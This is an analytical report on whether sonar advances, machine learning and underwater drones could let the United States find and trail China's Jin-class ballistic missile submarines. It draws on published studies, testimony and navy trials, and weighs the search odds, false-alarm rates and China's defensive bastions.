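# Whether AI-enabled anti-submarine warfare threatens China's ballistic missile submarines

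## China's missile submarines and how submarines are hunted

A nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarine (SSBN) carries long-range nuclear missiles and can fire them while submerged. Governments build SSBNs for second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. An enemy can photograph a missile silo and aim at it years in advance, but it cannot plan to destroy a submarine on patrol that could be almost anywhere in a large stretch of sea. If another navy detects and tracks an SSBN, the boat is much less likely to survive a first strike, according to a guide to the Chinese fleet by the Washington think tank CSIS.

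China keeps part of its nuclear force on Jin-class (Type 094) SSBNs. Analysts disagree about whether the United States could find and follow enough of them to take away China's ability to retaliate from the sea. Some of the methods in question already exist, while others would rely on better sensors, machine learning and uncrewed underwater vehicles (UUVs), which operate by remote control or autonomously. Zhao (2018) argued in *Tides of Change* that a survivable fleet would give Beijing less reason to enlarge its nuclear arsenal, and that growing American skill at hunting submarines might push it to reconsider its promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

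### The fleet in 2026

China has six Jin-class boats in service. Their home port is Longpo on Hainan Island, at the northern edge of the South China Sea, where a tunnel leads from the water into a mountain, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). The two newest boats seem to belong to an improved version that some Chinese journals call the 094A. Its larger hump led to speculation that it had 16 missile tubes, but satellite images showed the usual 12, and analysts later linked the changes to making the boat quieter. Since May 2025, one boat has also appeared occasionally at Jianggezhuang, an older northern base that had not hosted a Jin for almost a decade, for reasons that seem to be unknown outside China.

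Mike Brookes, the head of US naval intelligence, projected two additional Chinese SSBNs by 2027 (*Testimony of RADM Mike Brookes*, 2026). Asia Times reported that the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, assesses that China has already launched its seventh and eighth Jin-class boats. Launched boats still need fitting out and trials, and Egypt Independent cautions that the institute's totals count launches rather than boats on active duty.

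The Pentagon says that China has run "near-continuous" deterrence patrols since 2021. Kristensen and colleagues take the phrase to mean that a boat is out some of the time, with gaps. They found one gap on 8 March 2026, when satellite images showed all six of China's SSBNs in port, four at Longpo and two at the Bohai shipyard in Huludao, so the whole fleet could be located without sonar. US naval intelligence once estimated that an unbroken presence at sea takes at least five Jin-class boats, and with one of the six usually in the shipyard, China has only that minimum available. US officials have said in private that SSBNs on patrol may have nuclear warheads aboard, but no government has confirmed it.

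China has changed the missiles on its submarines more than the submarines themselves. The Jin class entered service with the JL-2, whose range of about 7,200 km covers Alaska, Hawaii and Guam from waters near China but not the continental United States. To threaten the mainland, a submarine had to pass the First Island Chain, the line of islands from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines that separates China's coastal seas from the Pacific. The JL-3's longer range eases that problem. The Pentagon's 2025 report puts it at roughly 10,000 km, according to Erickson's *Statement for the Record* (2026). Kristensen and colleagues estimate in the force table of *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) that by mid-2026 the JL-3 had replaced the JL-2 on all six boats, which have 72 launchers in total.

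How much the JL-3's range helps China depends on where the submarine is. Kristensen and colleagues calculate that the missile can reach the northwestern part of the continental United States from the Bohai Sea in the north. It cannot reach any of the continental United States from the South China Sea, where the submarines have their main base, and a submarine would have to sail past northeastern Japan to hit Washington. This is consistent with Brookes's testimony, in which he said only that the missile can hit "portions" of the United States from inside the First Island Chain.

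On 6 July 2026 China fired a missile from a submarine into the Pacific, more than 7,200 km away. China has not identified the missile or the submarine. Kristensen and colleagues believe the missile was a JL-2, although they also estimate that none remains deployed. RUSI's *The Maritime Leg of China's Naval Deterrent is Coming of Age* follows the common assumption that it was a JL-3.

The boat used in the July launch matters because China is developing a successor to the Jin class, the Type 096. US naval intelligence expects it to enter service between the late 2020s and the 2030s, with a new JL-4 missile able to reach large parts of the United States from protected waters. Erickson, a professor at the US Naval War College, thinks it will be China's first truly survivable SSBN. The Type 096 may be further along than the US estimate suggests. *China reveals advanced nuclear sub was used to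 test-fire missile* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported that China's state news agency wrote in October 2026 that the country's nuclear submarines had "reached the third generation" and had carried out the July launch. The Jin class counts as the second generation. But the agency was describing the whole line of submarines, so its statement is weak evidence that a Type 096 fired the missile. For now, American forces hunting China's missile submarines would be looking for Jins.

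### What gives a submarine away

Seawater stops light and most radio waves within a short distance, but it carries sound a long way. Sonar is therefore the main tool of anti-submarine warfare (ASW), the work of finding, tracking and, in war, destroying submarines.

Passive sonar detects a submarine by listening for the sound it makes, without emitting any. A nuclear submarine always makes some noise, both from the machinery that turns its reactor's heat into motion and from its propeller. Designers reduce this noise by mounting the machinery so that its vibration does not reach the hull, and by reshaping the propeller. Passive sonar keeps the listener hidden, but it works only if the target is loud enough to hear, and submarines have grown steadily quieter. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, cites the 2009 collision between a British and a French missile submarine in the Atlantic.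 China's Jin-class submarines are noisier than their American and Russian counterparts, though analysts dispute by how much.

Active sonar instead emits a pulse of sound and listens for the echo. It can detect a submarine that makes almost no noise, so navies have relied on it more as submarines have become quieter. But the echo is much weaker than the pulse, so a submarine can hear the sonar from much further away than the sonar can detect it, and can turn away. Coatings that absorb sound weaken the echo further. A navy can reduce the risk of exposing its own forces by putting a loud transmitter in one place and silent receivers in several others. This works well for a country guarding its own waters, where it matters little who hears the transmitter, but an American submarine hiding in a sea defended by China could reveal itself by transmitting.

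A submarine leaves other traces, all of which fade quickly. Its steel hull distorts the earth's magnetic field, which aircraft can detect from about a kilometre away. The distortion falls with the cube of distance, so the new quantum devices that some people claim work at six kilometres would have to detect a signal 216 times weaker than at one kilometre. The hull's electric field disappears into the background within tens of metres. A moving submarine also stirs up a wake, which can alter the sea surface enough for radar on an aircraft or satellite to detect. This works best against fast, shallow boats, but SSBNs patrol slowly and at depth. Lasers can penetrate the upper layer of clear water but not cloud, which covers the Taiwan Strait between half and four-fifths of the time. Stefanick finds no public evidence that any sensor in space can reliably search for and track SSBNs on patrol.

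### The stages of a hunt

A hunt has five stages: search, detection, identification, localisation and trailing. Each one can fail after the one before it has succeeded.

The first step in hunting a submarine is searching for it, and success depends on chance. Suppose a hunter needs ten days to sweep a patrol area lane by lane. That would be enough if the target stayed still, but a submarine moves and may enter a lane the hunter has already covered. The probability that the hunter has come within range of it after time *t* is then roughly 1 − e^(−t/T), where *T* is the ten days of a full sweep. This probability is 63% after ten days, 95% after thirty and 99% after forty-six, and it never reaches 100%. These figures are optimistic for the hunter because they assume a perfect sensor and a target that does not try to evade.

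A submarine within a sensor's range may still go undetected. The sensor records noise from waves, ships, animals and perhaps a submarine, and software has to decide whether the submarine's faint signal is there. The software can miss a real submarine, or it can raise a false alarm by mistaking noise or another object for one. Making it more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms. This trade-off is severe in ASW because submarines are so rare. A wide search involves thousands or millions of such decisions every hour, and at a million an hour, a false-alarm rate of one in a hundred thousand still produces ten false alarms an hour. Operators therefore turn the sensitivity down and miss quiet submarines as a result.

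The hunter must then identify what it has found, which could be an SSBN, an attack submarine (SSN, a nuclear-powered boat built to hunt ships and other submarines), a fishing vessel or a decoy. Shallow water makes this harder because it strips out some of the frequencies analysts use to tell vessels apart. It also makes deception easy. Stefanick notes that a defender could record one of its own SSBNs and play the recording on a loop.

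Localisation means establishing where the contact is. Passive sonar mostly gives only a direction, so to get the distance, the listener has to move and take bearings from several positions, or combine its bearings with those of another listener. The submarine's position then becomes less certain as it moves. At five knots, it can be anywhere within about 110 km of its last known position after twelve hours, a circle of nearly 39,000 square kilometres, larger than Belgium. If a new contact turns up inside that circle, the hunter has to decide whether it is the same boat, a different one or another false alarm. Wrong guesses produce tracks of submarines that do not exist, which look the same on the plot as real tracks.

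Trailing means following a submarine continuously and covertly after finding it, so that the hunter does not have to search again. It is the hardest stage to sustain. For weeks, the trailing boat has to be quiet enough to escape notice and fast enough to keep pace while manoeuvring for fresh bearings. American attack submarines managed this against the Soviet Union. One former commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled that the navy knew where every Soviet SSBN was and had an attack submarine following each one that was at sea. The American boats were quieter and faster than their targets, and Stefanick argues that covert trailing on bearings alone becomes unreliable unless the trailing boat has both advantages.

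A hunter can also avoid the random search by waiting outside the harbour and trailing a submarine from there. Chinese military academics particularly worry about this. Brookes testified that they see a high risk that American surveillance will detect submarines as they leave port.

### Bastions and ocean transparency

How SSBNs are hunted depends on where they patrol. American SSBNs patrol alone in the open ocean and rely on its size, tens of millions of square kilometres, to make searching for them hopeless. China has so far done something closer to what the Soviet navy did late in the Cold War, which was to keep its SSBNs in a bastion, a sea area near home that a navy protects with ships, aircraft, mines and sensors. In the South China Sea, warships and aircraft usually escort Chinese SSBNs. A bastion is much smaller than an ocean, so it is in principle easier to search, but the hunter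 has to search within range of the defender's weapons. Protecting a bastion also ties up ships and aircraft that the defender cannot use elsewhere.

Each of China's possible bastions has a drawback. The South China Sea has deep water, but the JL-3 cannot reach the continental United States from there. The Bohai Sea is within range but very shallow, and the neighbouring Yellow Sea is nowhere deeper than 140 metres, about the length of a Jin-class submarine. In a long war, China could also send some submarines out of a bastion and into the Pacific if it thought the risk worth taking.

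The intent of an ASW operation matters as much as its location. Strategic ASW deliberately targets an opponent's SSBNs. The United States openly planned to do this in 1986, when its Maritime Strategy called for sending attack submarines into the Soviet bastions. Tactical ASW targets the opponent's other submarines, to protect ships and targets on land. Both use the same sensors, boats and aircraft, often in the same waters. A Chinese commander who detects an American submarine near a bastion therefore cannot be sure which kind of operation it is conducting, and Zhao warns that Beijing could mistake tactical ASW for strategic ASW.

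Some people expect technology to bring about ocean transparency, a condition in which navies can reliably locate submerged submarines over large areas. This is a much stronger claim than that detection will improve. Seif (2026), who commands the US submarine force, distinguishes the two in *Preserving America's Undersea Advantage in the Indo-Pacific*. He expects the sensor network that China is building against American submarines to narrow their margin of stealth near chokepoints and other important areas, but not to make the sea transparent. The same distinction applies when the United States hunts Chinese submarines.

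To carry out a disarming first strike, an attacker would have to know where every SSBN at sea was at the same time, and keep track of them all until the order came. If China had four boats at sea and the United States had a 90% chance of holding the trail on each, it would hold all four only 66% of the time, assuming the chances are independent. In the remaining third of cases, at least one boat would escape with twelve missiles aboard. If China had only one boat at sea, as its patrol record suggests is common, the United States would have to trail only that boat.

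There are three main positions on how this contest will turn out. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese arms-control scholar, calculated in 2011 that the Jin class was too noisy to be safe. Stefanick argues that new technology will protect SSBNs more than it threatens them. Zhao argues that the outcome depends on who invests in the technology, and how.

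## Whether Chinese submarines can be found and followed with existing methods

The case that they can starts with noise. Wu (2011), in *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces*, concluded that the Jin class was noisy and vulnerable even in shallow water, where submarines are hard to hear. He used the passive sonar equation, which relates a submarine's noise to the distance at which a listener can detect it:

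SL + AG − TL − NL = DT

Every term is in decibels (dB), and an increase of 10 dB means ten times the sound power. The source level, SL, is the loudness of the submarine close to its hull. Transmission loss, TL, is how much the sound weakens on its way to the listener, and it increases with distance. The noise level, NL, is the background sound of the sea. Array gain, AG, is the improvement from using many underwater microphones together to pick out sound from one direction and reduce noise from the others. The detection threshold, DT, is the weakest signal, relative to the noise, that the sonar can reliably detect.

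Wu gave the Jin a source level of 140 dB and the American listener an array gain of 10 dB and a detection threshold of −12 dB, which means the sonar can detect a signal with about a sixteenth of the power of the noise that remains after array gain. The submarine is detectable as long as its sound loses no more than 140 + 10 + 12 − NL decibels on the way to the listener, where NL is the background noise level. In a quiet sea, with noise of 70 dB, the maximum loss is 92 dB and the detection range is 49.8 km. In a noisy sea, at 96 dB, the maximum loss is 66 dB and the range falls to 4.1 km. For a submarine with a source level of 120 dB, the range is 8.2 km in the quiet sea and 0.4 km in the noisy one.

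Wu estimates that covert trailing requires a detection range of about 10 km, because the trailing boat needs room to manoeuvre and a margin for error. If the boat can hear an SSBN 10 km away and follows 5 km behind, it has about half an hour to react before an SSBN that turns away at five knots is out of earshot. If it can hear only as far as 4 km and follows 3 km behind, it has about six minutes. A 140 dB submarine can be heard from more than 10 km away unless the background noise exceeds roughly 88 dB, but a 120 dB submarine can't be heard from that far even in the quietest sea Wu considered.

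### How loud the Jin class is

The figure of 140 dB is inferred from a chart that US naval intelligence published in 2009. The chart ranked the Jin as noisier than the Delta III, a Soviet SSBN of the 1970s, and easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines. Stefanick notes that the Akula was about as detectable as the American Los Angeles class, which would make the Jin noisier than both. But he also cites a Chinese source from the early 2000s that put the Jin at 120 dB, "on a par with the Los Angeles". The two figures may not measure noise in the same way. If they do, they differ by a factor of a hundred in sound power, which is enough to determine whether an American submarine could trail a Jin at all.

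China has also had 17 years since the chart to make its boats quieter. Chinese sources believe the 094A has better internal machinery, according to research that Stefanick cites. Zhao doubts that any version of the class can become truly quiet, because the large missile compartment, the many flood openings in the casing and the propeller design all make noise. Russia and Western countries got quiet SSBNs by designing them to be quiet from the start.

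The larger improvement is likely to come with the Type 096. Erickson says Chinese submarines may be jumping from something like an early Victor III, a Soviet attack submarine of the late 1970s, to something like an Improved Akula I. He attributes the progress partly to Russian technology, some of it shared and some stolen. According to Brookes, China's newest attack submarines already have ducted propulsors, which reduce noise. A Chinese admiral claimed on state television in 2017 that China was more than ten years ahead of the United States in a related technology. Zhao reports that others questioned this because Chinese submarine propulsion had been so far behind.

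A submarine's noise also depends on its speed. Wu assumed four to eight knots. Most Chinese experts say that SSBNs patrol at about that speed, but some say 15 or 16 knots, according to Zhao. At 15 or 16 knots, the propeller creates bubbles that collapse noisily, so a Jin would be easier to hear than Wu calculated.

Zhao adds that Wu based his conclusion on average noise over the continental shelf in the northern South China Sea. The deep ocean is usually much quieter, so American sonar would detect the same submarine from further away there. This is a problem for China because its submarines have to enter deep water to threaten most of the United States.

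Even within the South China Sea, acoustic conditions vary widely. Stefanick cites measurements showing that background noise in the deep central part can change by a factor of 100, or 20 dB, between winter and summer. Along the edge of the shelf east of Hainan, a small change in direction can alter transmission loss by 20 to 30 dB. Either effect is as large as the difference between a 140 dB submarine and a 120 dB one. A trail lasting weeks would probably pass through both good and bad conditions, and the hunter could lose the submarine in the bad ones.

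### Straits and listening lines

Geography makes Chinese submarines easier to find when they leave coastal waters. To reach the Pacific, they have to pass through one of a few straits in the First Island Chain, such as the Miyako Strait, between the Japanese islands of Miyako and Okinawa, or the Bashi Channel, between Taiwan and the Philippines. The United States and its allies watch these straits closely. Zhao also describes a reported chain of American seabed microphones, known as the Fish Hook, that runs south of the Philippines to Indonesia and on to India's Andaman Islands. It would also cover the routes to the Indian Ocean.

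The surveillance has detected some Chinese submarines. In 2004 Japanese, Taiwanese and American forces reportedly detected an old Chinese attack submarine on its way home from the Pacific. In January 2018 Japan reportedly detected a submerged Type 093 near the disputed Senkaku Islands, which China calls the Diaoyu. The second case is more relevant to the Jin, because the Type 093 may be about as noisy, according to Zhao. But only detections make the news, so neither case shows what share of submarines gets through unnoticed.

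A Chinese naval study estimated how well American sonar would work near the Miyako Strait. In the results Stefanick reproduces, a large seabed array would detect a slow submarine at 5 to 63 km, depending on the conditions and the method of analysis, and a fast one at 50 to 90 km. A smaller array towed behind a ship would detect a slow submarine at only 1 to 6 km. The strait is about 250 km wide, so covering it against slow submarines would take two seabed arrays in a line at the longest detection range and 25 at the shortest. Stefanick concludes that reliable coverage would need a robust set of sensors, and that China could jam them or attack their communication links in a war.

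Chinese analysts have also suggested that surface warships could escort an SSBN into the Pacific, where it would break away and start its patrol alone. Zhao could not establish whether the navy has tried this, though Chinese surface fleets now train in the western Pacific much more often than before.

The JL-3 missile makes the straits less important. Brookes testified that its range lets Jin-class boats operate from protected bastions instead of making "vulnerable transits through detection zones". A boat based on Hainan would first have to reach the Bohai Sea, the bastion within range of the American mainland, either through the Taiwan Strait or by going out past the island chain and back in. Once the boat is there, an opponent has to search the bastion to find it.

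### Searching a bastion

Stefanick worked out how long that search might take. He assumed that China has five SSBNs at sea, each patrolling its own region of 600,000 square kilometres. Together, the regions cover about three million square kilometres, made up of the Yellow Sea, the Bohai and parts of the East and South China Seas. In his scenario, the United States knows the boundaries of every region and sends two attack submarines to each, and China does nothing to stop them. Each attack submarine moves at 10 km/h and detects every SSBN within 10 km, with no false alarms.

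Each attack submarine can search a strip 20 km wide and cover 200 square kilometres an hour. Two of them need 1,500 hours, or about 63 days, to sweep a region once. If the SSBNs are moving, the random-search formula gives a chance of about 1 − e^(−t/62.5) of finding a given SSBN by day *t*. After 60 days, the chance is 62% for each SSBN and only about 10% for finding all five. After 180 days, it is roughly 95% for each and 77% (0.95⁵) for all five.

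Finding only some of the submarines would not disarm China. After 60 days, the Americans would on average have found three of the five, leaving two with a total of 24 missiles. The calculation counts a submarine as found once it is first detected, so it leaves out the work of tracking the submarines already found while searching for the rest.

Except for the detection range, Stefanick chose these assumptions to favour the hunter, and a quick disarming strike still looks difficult. He took the range of 10 km from the lower part of the Chinese estimates for the Miyako Strait, because sound carries less well in shallow bastions. If an American submarine could hear a Jin from much further away, the search would be much shorter.

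### What the defences add

China would try to slow the hunters down, and the cheapest way is to give them false contacts to investigate. Stefanick notes that the delay depends on how often a hunter meets a false contact and how long it takes to check one. If a hunter meets one in every ten hours of searching and spends five hours checking it, a 63-day sweep takes 94 days, and the chance of finding all five SSBNs in 60 days falls from about 10% to about 2%. Decoys that imitate an SSBN and the heavy merchant traffic in the South China Sea could both produce such false contacts.

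An American submarine that spends months searching a bastion also gives China months to find it. The submarine may come within range of seabed sensors as it searches, so China can detect it without knowing beforehand where it is. If the American submarine takes 60 days on average to find an SSBN, and the sensors take 20 days on average to detect the American submarine, China makes the first detection three times out of four. Adding sensors improves those odds.

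Trailing carries a similar risk, because an SSBN can deliberately sail past friendly sensors that can detect a submarine following it. Navies call this delousing. It works even if the SSBN's crew doesn't know it is being followed, and it takes little effort because the defender knows where to look. The CIA judged in the 1970s that the Soviet navy saw trailing Western SSBNs as unworkable, partly because it expected the SSBNs to be deloused.

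Once China has located an American submarine, it can send aircraft, ships or its own submarines after it. American patrol aircraft would struggle to help, since they would have to fly within reach of Chinese air defences. China also has a large stock of naval mines, some of which it can switch on and off remotely. Mines suit shallow water near a port, where an American submarine might otherwise wait for an SSBN to leave. Stefanick points out that the United States could also lay mines on the SSBNs' routes, but it would have to carry them much further and replace them under fire.

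How well a bastion would work depends on China's skill at hunting submarines, which is uneven. Erickson counts seven ocean surveillance ships launched since 2017 and describes a growing network of sensors inside the First Island Chain. But he reports that Chinese naval experts think they know the undersea environment much less well than the Americans do, and that the United States keeps major advantages in stealth and experience. Stefanick's case for the bastion is therefore stronger for the future than for 2026.

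The protection also takes a lot of resources. According to Zhao, China's missiles can make a sea unsafe for enemy ships, but making it safe for China's own submarines means driving out foreign submarines and aircraft. That is harder in the South China Sea, which has some of the world's busiest shipping lanes and several other navies, than in the fairly isolated seas the Soviet Union used. China also has only six nuclear attack submarines to draw on, according to Brookes, along with more than 50 diesel-electric boats and a growing number of submarines that carry cruise missiles.

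### The shortage of attack submarines

The United States is short of attack submarines. In 1985 it had 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific. At a March 2026 hearing, recorded in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Part of Your World* (2026), Vice Admiral Seif gave the current number as 48. He said that more than 20 American submarines were at sea that day, including SSBNs and boats carrying cruise missiles. Asked for his priorities, he said that if he had one dollar he would spend it on searching wide areas, because the Pacific is so vast and potential enemies are adding submarines.

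Stefanick's search would take ten attack submarines. According to Zhao, some American experts estimate from Cold War experience that keeping one attack submarine on an SSBN's trail requires five in the fleet, to allow for transit, training and maintenance. At that ratio, keeping ten searching indefinitely would take 50, two more than the United States has. The navy could send a larger share to sea for a few months in a crisis, but it would then need them for other work too. In a war over Taiwan, attack submarines would be sinking Chinese ships and protecting American carriers and supply vessels. Others would probably be watching Russia's Pacific coast and North Korea.

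### Putting the two calculations together

Wu and Stefanick reach opposite conclusions partly because they calculate different things. Wu calculates the range at which a hunter can hear a Jin, but not how long it would take to get that close. Stefanick calculates the search time, but only for a range of 10 km. The table puts Wu's ranges into Stefanick's model and leaves everything else the same. Neither author published this combination.

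| Submarine and sea | Detection range | Time for one full sweep | Chance of finding all five in 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 dB, quiet sea | 49.8 km | 13 days | 96% |
| Stefanick's assumption | 10 km | 63 days | 9% |
| 120 dB, quiet sea | 8.2 km | 76 days | 5% |
| 140 dB, noisy sea | 4.1 km | 152 days | 0.4% |
| 120 dB, noisy sea | 0.4 km | more than 4 years | almost zero |

For the same 140 dB submarine, the chance varies from 0.4% to 96% depending only on how noisy the sea is. Small changes in range have a large effect because the hunter has to succeed five times. The top row overstates the United States' chances because it assumes a quiet sea across all five regions at once, and China's coastal waters are full of ships. But if the Jin is a 140 dB submarine, it would be in serious danger in quiet, deep water. A 120 dB submarine would have a good chance of surviving a two-month search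 anywhere.

The number of SSBNs at sea also matters. If China had only one at sea and the United States had to search the whole three million square kilometres, ten American attack submarines with a 10 km detection range would have a 62% chance of finding it within 60 days. China could improve its odds by sending more boats to sea at the start of a crisis, though the United States might see them leave and interpret their departure as preparation for an attack.

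These odds don't apply if an American submarine is already trailing the SSBN when the crisis begins. Stefanick accepts this, and calls continuous trailing from peacetime the most plausible way to threaten SSBNs. James Fanell, a former intelligence director of the US Pacific Fleet, told Congress in 2018 that Chinese SSBNs were not loud enough for the navy to count on finding them once a crisis had started, so it had to follow each one from the beginning of its patrol.

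Zhao calculates that trailing one to three Chinese SSBNs at sea would occupy five to fifteen American attack submarines. That is between a tenth and a third of the present fleet, a large commitment but a possible one. Trailing would also require the American boats to be quieter than their targets, and Stefanick thinks they are very unlikely to regain the lead in quietness they had over the Soviet navy. His view is more convincing for the Type 096 than for the Jins now in service, if Erickson's comparison of the Jins with the early Victor III is about right.

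A hunter can also lose contact with the submarine it is trailing and then have to search for it. This happened more often as Soviet submarines became quieter in the late 1980s. Owen Cote, an American specialist whom Zhao quotes, recalled several occasions when the entire US Navy had to deploy to find and keep contact with a single Soviet submarine.

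## Whether machine learning would expose them

Sonar range, false contacts and a shortage of attack submarines all limit an American hunt for Jins. Machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples, could ease all three. It could pick fainter signals out of the noise, tell submarines from fishing boats, combine readings from many sensors, predict where a submarine will go next, and steer underwater drones.

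David Stupples, an electronics professor at City St George's, University of London, wrote in Asia Times that by the 2030s such methods may make the oceans as open to sensors as radar made the skies. He called this technically ambitious because water layers of different temperature and saltiness distort the signals. He suggested that quantum magnetometers could in theory detect a steel hull tens of kilometres away, although a hull's magnetic distortion fades quickly with distance.

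### What better detection is worth

Stefanick's search model gives a rough estimate of the benefit of better software. Engineers call the improvement processing gain, and a gain of 3 dB lets sonar detect a signal half as strong with the same microphones. If the power of a sound falls with the square of distance, this gain increases a detection range of 10 km to about 14 km. Two attack submarines could then sweep a region of 600,000 square kilometres in about 45 days instead of 63, and the chance of finding all five SSBNs within 60 days would rise from about 9% to 22%. This calculation is illustrative and does not appear in Stefanick's paper. The table extends it to larger gains.

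| Processing gain | Detection range | Chance of finding all five in 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 km | 9% |
| 3 dB | 14 km | 22% |
| 6 dB | 20 km | 45% |
| 10 dB | 32 km | 78% |

Predicting a submarine's movements would help in the same way. If software could rule out half of each region, the search would go twice as fast, the same improvement as a 6 dB gain would bring. But the software would need tracks from many past patrols to learn a crew's habits, and China could tell its captains to vary their routes.

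Modest gains would therefore matter, but making a submarine 3 dB quieter would cancel a 3 dB gain. Stefanick expects quieter submarine designs to more than cancel the gains from new processing methods. The two public estimates of the Jin's noise differ by 20 dB, which is more than any gain in the table.

### Results on recorded ships

Navies do not publish their submarine recordings, so academic researchers mostly train their software on merchant ships. Two widely used collections are DeepShip, with about 47 hours of sound from 265 vessels in the Strait of Georgia in Canada, and ShipsEar, with about three hours from 11 types of vessel.

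The best results on these collections look almost perfect. *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) retrained a neural network that had learned from 300,000 hours of human speech to sort ships by type, and it was right more than 99% of the time on both collections. When trained on DeepShip alone and tested on ShipsEar recordings from an unfamiliar site, it recognised 80% of five-second clips and 29 of 30 full recordings, while ordinary networks recognised between 16 and 21 of the 30. But all 30 recordings were of passenger ships. A network that labelled too many vessels as passenger ships would also do well, so the test does not measure how often it would raise a false alarm.

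The 99% figures may also be too high. If clips of one ship appear in both the training data and the test data, a network can score well by memorising that ship. Huang and colleagues divided five-second clips between the two sets and do not describe keeping each ship's clips in the same set. In *UniqueShip*, Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) found that their network identified the type of ship about 70% of the time when they divided DeepShip recordings at random, but only about 58% of the time when they kept each ship's recordings together. On another collection, the same change reduced accuracy from 82–89% to 35–42%.

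Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*. Their network reached 99% on ShipsEar, where they could not tell which clips came from the same recording. On DeepShip, where they kept recordings apart, its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 0.72 out of 1. A network 71 times larger did no better.

Memorising individual vessels is partly useful to a navy, which would like to recognise each of the six Jins. The lower figures are a better guide for a submarine the navy has never recorded, such as the first Type 096. More data also improves accuracy slowly. Hashemi and colleagues found that doubling the number of ships added about 2.5 percentage points, while doubling the hours of sound from the same ships added about one. Since there are only six Jins, the United States can get more data on them only by recording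 the same boats for longer.

Merchant ships are also much easier to detect than submarines. Hashemi and colleagues used only ships within 2 km of the microphone, whereas a navy hunting submarines needs to hear a quieter vessel from much further away. *Do bioacoustic foundation models hear through the noise?* (Jean-Labadye, Farrugia and colleagues, 2026) tested four networks on weaker signals, using animal sounds from the Kerguelen Plateau in the southern Indian Ocean. The strength of the sound relative to the noise affected the results more than the choice of network. The networks did best when the noise in the test matched the noise in training. Training on a mixture of noise levels did not improve the overall score, which stayed low.

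*From Signals to Evidence* (2026) reports a better result for faint signals, using a language model that estimates a vessel's direction from sonar data. At −30 dB, where the signal has a thousandth of the power of the noise, the model gave the right direction in 278 of 288 cases and was 15 degrees off in the other ten. However, Part I of the paper leaves tests on real recordings to future research. One check at −30 dB also used only 96 samples with no vessel present. Even if the software raised no false alarms on those samples, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%, and a navy searching a sea needs a far lower rate.

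### False alarms and combined sensors

A rough calculation with invented but plausible numbers shows why. Suppose a sonar array covers 100 directions, and each is checked for a submarine every 400 seconds. That makes 21,600 checks a day. At one false alarm per 10,000 checks, the array produces about two false alarms a day, and a network of 1,000 arrays produces about 2,000. If an aircraft or submarine needs five hours to investigate each one, the network's false alarms would keep about 450 aircraft and submarines busy around the clock.

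Combining sensors could reduce this number. If two arrays cover the same water and the software reports only what both detect, the false-alarm rate falls to one in 100 million, provided their errors are independent. The whole network would then raise less than one false alarm a day. But it would also miss submarines that only one array detects, and a good decoy could fool both. Stefanick adds that software can track fainter targets if the sensors share raw data instead of contact reports. That requires much more communication, which an enemy can disrupt.

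The best-known claim for combining sensors comes from China. In August 2025 a team led by Meng Hao, an engineer at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, wrote in the journal *Electronics Optics & Control* about an AI system for hunting submarines. The system combines data from sonar buoys dropped by helicopters, other underwater sensors and radar with measurements of the water's temperature and salt content. It then works out where the submarine is and where to search next. Chen reported in *AI could cut a submarine’s survival chance to 5%* that only one submarine in 20 would escape.

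According to DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025), the system located its target in about 95% of cases, even when the submarine zigzagged or released decoys and drones. heise online's *Only 5 percent chance of escape* lists lying still as another tactic the system can respond to. The 95% figure comes from computer simulations rather than trials at sea, so it depends on how realistically the team simulated the sea, the sensors and the submarine's crew.

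Paul Schmitt, a naval warfare expert at the US Naval War College, told DW that AI could make submarine hunting more successful. But he thinks it is optimistic to expect a fully networked system for now, because the underwater environment is complex and submarines keep improving too. DW suggested that China might publicise such work as psychological warfare.

The study is evidence about a technique, not about American capabilities. A system that relies on helicopters would also be more useful to China than to the United States in these waters, because Chinese air defences would threaten American helicopters over a bastion, while Chinese helicopters could hunt American submarines there. Even if an American system found each submarine 95% of the time, it would find all six Jins only 74% of the time, assuming detections are independent.

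### What navies have tested

The United States and its allies have started using machine learning on sonar data from aircraft. Under their AUKUS security partnership, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States developed an algorithm that lets each country process data from the others' sonobuoys, the floating sonar devices that aircraft drop into the sea. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the three countries had 141 P-8 patrol aircraft between them.

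AUKUS software first flew on an Australian P-8A during an exercise in 2025, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025). The Australian officer leading the project said the software lets crews locate and identify adversaries faster than people could alone. A colleague described the AI as "a helper, not a decider". Britain is behind Australia. In *Boeing P-8* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the defence minister Luke Pollard said only that British P-8s would carry the algorithms in the future.

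In July 2026 the US Navy tested another system, Lockheed Martin's SensorMAX, near Hawaii. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) reported that helicopters dropped sonobuoys and the software helped their crews identify targets. Lockheed says that a crew can monitor eight sonobuoy feeds at once, twice as many as before, and that operators can label a new sound and retrain the software in under five minutes.

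These accounts give no detection ranges or false-alarm rates. They are good evidence that the software saves crews time, but not that it lets them hear quieter submarines.

### Replacing attack submarines with drones

Drones could make up for the shortage of attack submarines if they could search for SSBNs and trail them without help. Better AI would make them more independent, but it would not remove their other limits. Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution said in an interview for *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026) that basic physics limits drones' range, speed and communications. The US Navy's largest drone project, Boeing's Orca, is about five years late. AUKUS plans to deliver new equipment for underwater drones from 2027, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2026).

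Endurance is a particular problem for drones trailing submarines. Stefanick cites a Chinese study which calculated that a large drone with an improved power source could travel about 2,780 km at five knots, roughly the speed of an SSBN on patrol. That would give it 12 days at sea, including the journey to the patrol area and back. At twice the speed, it would run out of energy after 30 hours and 560 km. A diesel engine would take it further but make it easier to hear. Making a drone quieter usually makes it bigger, which increases drag and uses more energy.

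Several drones could take turns, but covering a large area would require about 100,000 of them in the water, plus others in transit or under repair. Stefanick's estimate is for a relay across 10 million square kilometres of ocean, with one drone every 10 km and each able to call a replacement from that distance.

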